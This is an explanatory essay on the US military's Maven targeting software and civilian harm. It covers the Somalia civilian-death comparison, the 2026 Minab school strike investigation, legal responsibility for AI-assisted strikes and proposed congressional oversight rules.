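Shabibi also compared civilian harm across a whole campaign, in Somalia, before and after the US military began using Maven there. According to Manson's reporting, the software came into use in December 2017 at Baledogle, a Somali airbase where American special forces were stationed. Developers had trained its models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm had increased, and found no evidence that AI had reduced it. The Intercept published the investigation on the same day, 18 November 2026, under a stronger headline, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026).

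The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, so the analysis can compare only periods, and much else changed between them:

| Date | Change in Somalia |
|---|---|
| March 2017 | President Trump reportedly declares parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which lifts a rule requiring near certainty that a strike won't harm civilians |
| April to November 2017 | American troops increase from a few dozen to more than 500 |
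| From July 2017 | American air strikes increase sharply |
| December 2017 | Maven reportedly arrives |
| 2018 | American forces carry out 47 strikes, up from 35 in 2017 |

The Intercept (2020) reported the change of rules, and the troop numbers and the July escalation come from ACLED, which collects data on armed conflicts. The annual totals are in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties* (2019). AFRICOM, the American military headquarters for Africa, told the magazine that strikes had increased because its local partners had become more capable and were finding more targets.

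The number of strikes rose by about a third from 2017 to 2018. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, total deaths would have risen by the same proportion, with or without new software. The looser rules could also have raised that average. They had been in force for about nine months when Maven arrived, but the escalation they permitted had just begun.

The same changes could also hide a benefit. If looser rules would have doubled civilian deaths per strike, but better detection limited the increase to 50%, deaths per strike would still have risen after Maven arrived. The comparison therefore supports Shabibi's cautious conclusion that there is no evidence of reduced harm much better than it supports the idea that AI caused the increase. It does challenge officials' claims that AI makes strikes safer. The Pentagon could test those claims by comparing strikes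 with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

Even the number of civilian deaths is disputed. AFRICOM has acknowledged six over years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars has recorded 103 suspected incidents that may have killed up to 170 civilians, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

Part of the difference arises because AFRICOM accepts a claim only if the evidence makes it more likely than not. In October 2026 it decided that claims of 10 to 12 deaths around the town of Jamaame did not meet this standard, although it confirmed carrying out strikes there on 14 and 15 November 2025. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that the command didn't say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded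 12 civilian deaths in the area over the next three days, but there was also ground fighting, and the network's data don't identify who caused each death. Airwars' wider count may likewise include deaths that American forces didn't cause, while AFRICOM's misses any that its staff couldn't or didn't confirm.

### The school in Minab, 2026

The death toll from the missile strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, remains uncertain. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, and a New York Times report from March put the number at 175. In September, a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 civilian deaths in two strikes, 22 of them in the town of Lamerd, which leaves about 156 for Minab. AP (2026), a reconstruction published more than 120 days after the strike, found no complete list of the dead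 and could not establish how many munitions hit the school.

The first explanation was that the coordinates were based on outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to the New York Times report cited in TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*. Investigators were also looking at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whose satellite images help staff confirm targets. Several organisations therefore had a chance to notice the school.

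Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, described the Revolutionary Guard compound as a deliberate target, probably from a list that American staff had compiled over decades. Military lawyers check that list, and reviewers would normally have rechecked the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The sources blamed people for the error, but they mostly described how the process usually works and had no record of what each reviewer did in this case.

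The UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had failed to verify this adequately, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. This is compatible with the deliberate-target account, since the building could have been on an old list and a report about the commander could have determined when to attack it. If so, the strike had something in common with the failed attacks on Iraqi leaders in 2003, and there may have been less time for checks than the deliberate-target account implies.

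The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a hit on the compound next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. That is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission judged that the failure went beyond negligence because the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway.

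The State Department dismissed the report and accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also found that the Iranian government had committed crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

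It remains unclear whether software played a part in the strike. In March, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about it. According to Military Times, the House members asked whether staff had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified the target. The Pentagon has not publicly answered. Detection software may have had no role, since the coordinates reportedly came from an existing database. But Maven could still have shown a commander the old entry sooner or ranked it higher, and investigators could find out only from its logs.

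The official inquiry has moved slowly:

- In March, a preliminary military investigation found that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then began a fuller one and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.
- In July, CNN reported that a separate intelligence review had stalled. Its first two phases had confirmed American responsibility, but nobody had authorised the third, according to Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, and relays CNN here.
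- In the same month, members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Around that time President Trump told reporters that he hadn't read the Pentagon's report, and added: "I don't think it was us."
- In October, the Pentagon was planning to hold back its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). It does not appear to have released the report since.

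An American official told AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that a missile had hit the school site. A lack of early information about what the missile hit therefore can't explain the delay, although finding out why it hit the site may have taken much longer.

### Who may have to answer for a strike

An operator who knowingly passes on a false identification may face criminal charges. Honest mistakes rarely lead to prosecution, because war crimes generally require intent or, under some legal standards, recklessness. A military can still retrain, discipline or dismiss someone for carelessness.

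The commander who approves an attack is responsible for that decision. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said after Minab that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", rather than a machine or a software engineer. Command responsibility in the strict legal sense is narrower. It makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if the commanders knew or had reason to know of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them.

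A developer might have hidden a known fault or falsified a test, which could amount to fraud against the government. Victims have little chance of suing successfully in American courts. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, relatives of the passengers sued the government and the companies that built the ship's combat system. A federal appeals court dismissed all their claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) because American law bars suits over combat in wartime. The same reasoning would probably protect the supplier of a targeting model.

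A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever person or program made the mistake. Under Additional Protocol I, a state that breaks the rules must pay compensation if the case demands it. This duty does not depend on finding one guilty person, but few courts can enforce it. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on the airliner, without admitting legal liability. Luul Dahir Mohamed's family told The Intercept that they had received neither compensation nor an apology.

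An ally may supply the data for another state's strike, as the Americans did when they told Ukraine about a suspected launcher. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state shares responsibility for another's unlawful act if it helps while knowing the circumstances that make the act unlawful. An ally might meet this test if it kept sending a detector's alerts after learning that most were false, but probably not if it passed on a wrong identification in good faith.

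### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by learning machines whose behaviour nobody could predict. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. People normally deserve blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. If a weapon chooses its own targets by methods its makers can't fully explain, perhaps neither they nor the commander meets those conditions.

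The argument is different for a decision aid, because a person still approves the attack. The operator may not know why the software marked a vehicle. The commander relies on the operator and on a tool that the force has approved. The developer did not choose the target and may not have foreseen the conditions in which staff used the model. Each can point to someone else, and each may have acted reasonably, so nobody seems to deserve the blame for the deaths.

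The usual argument is that command responsibility already covers strikes that rely on machine learning. Commanders have always acted on reports from scouts, informants and radio intercepts that they couldn't fully check, and they remain responsible for how far they trust those reports. On this view, a machine-learning detector is one more source. In Barisha, the ground commander called in the attack, so it is clear who made the decision, and the open question is whether it was reasonable.

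That reply is right about who decided, but the law provides less accountability than it suggests. Command responsibility in the strict sense requires a crime by a subordinate, and software can't commit one. If every person in the chain made an honest mistake, there may be no crime. The commander could still be directly liable for a reckless order, but reasonably trusting an approved tool would not be criminal.

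The same gap in responsibility exists without machine learning. Investigators found no crime after the 2021 Kabul strike, and nobody was held accountable for the deaths of Luul Dahir Mohamed and her daughter, although people made the known mistakes in both cases. Decision aids can make the problem worse by involving more people, most of them far from the strike, and by hiding the reasons for a recommendation.

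Testing a detector also gives investigators a measured error rate, which they don't have for informants. Suppose tests show that a detector wrongly identifies one lorry in 50 as a launcher. An officer who approves a single attack may reasonably believe that the vehicle is a launcher, but a senior commander who orders staff to attack thousands of vehicles based only on the detector's output knows that some of them will be lorries. That commander could have required another source for each identification, and can't blame the operator for an error rate that was in the test report.

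The best way to narrow the responsibility gap is to make named people responsible for the tool as well as the strike. One officer could certify where staff may use a model and what checks they must add, and another could be required to withdraw it when its results deteriorate. If the certifying officer approved a detector for use in snow without testing it there, investigators would have a specific decision to examine. Some accidents would still happen for which nobody deserves punishment, and only the state can compensate for those.

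### Civilian-harm offices and new legislation

In 2022, after the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a plan to prevent civilian harm and respond better when it happened. The plan led to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was meant to collect lessons from past strikes and help commanders apply them. Specialists also joined the regional headquarters. Their work overlaps with an investigator's because they gather claims, compare them with strike records and look for patterns that wouldn't show up in a review of one case.

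Hegseth's cuts to the centre and to Central Command's casualty team came in February 2026, the month the war with Iran began. The one person left on that team could not investigate many claims from a campaign of more than 13,000 strikes. Even at one claim a day, reviewing 300 would take most of a year. The cuts make it less likely that anyone will find errors that are smaller than the one in Minab and attract no journalists. They don't explain the Minab error itself, since no public evidence shows that the lost staff would have reviewed that target.

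Public reporting still depends largely on what the military chooses to release. The results of the second Barisha review and the Minab report remain unpublished. In Somalia, AFRICOM publishes its conclusions about some claims but may not explain how it tested them.

Congress has begun to consider rules for targeting software. Under the House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon's AI policy would also have to cover software that helps staff plan operations, develop targets, choose weapons or recommend attacks, or that has a material influence on that work. *Directive 3000.09* excludes systems that aren't weapons, so the bill would bring tools like Maven under a policy written for what they do. The bill would not by itself set an acceptable error rate or a minimum time for review.

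The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that Congress should go further. It borrows from software companies, some of which stop releasing new features when a service fails more often than an agreed limit. Under the proposed rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the AI system in comparable missions, an independent review of the data and approvals, and a public explanation of what the system did. The International Committee of the Red Cross has also recommended reviews after operations, and retesting or suspension when doubts arise about a system's reliability or legality.

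According to the article, Maven supported almost all American strikes in Iran, so suspending the whole platform might leave commanders with slower tools and less information about civilians. An enemy could also make false claims to trigger a suspension. Congress could reduce both problems by limiting the suspension to the suspect component, such as one detector or one set of old target entries, and by letting staff continue with a manual check.

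The rule would also need someone outside the chain of command to decide which evidence is credible. In Barisha, the military rejected the survivor's claim, so a rule that relied on the military's judgement would never have applied. In Minab, the evidence of harm was overwhelming within days, but the role of AI is still unknown. If the rule required proof that the software was involved before an investigation could begin, it would fail there too, because the Pentagon holds the records that could prove it.
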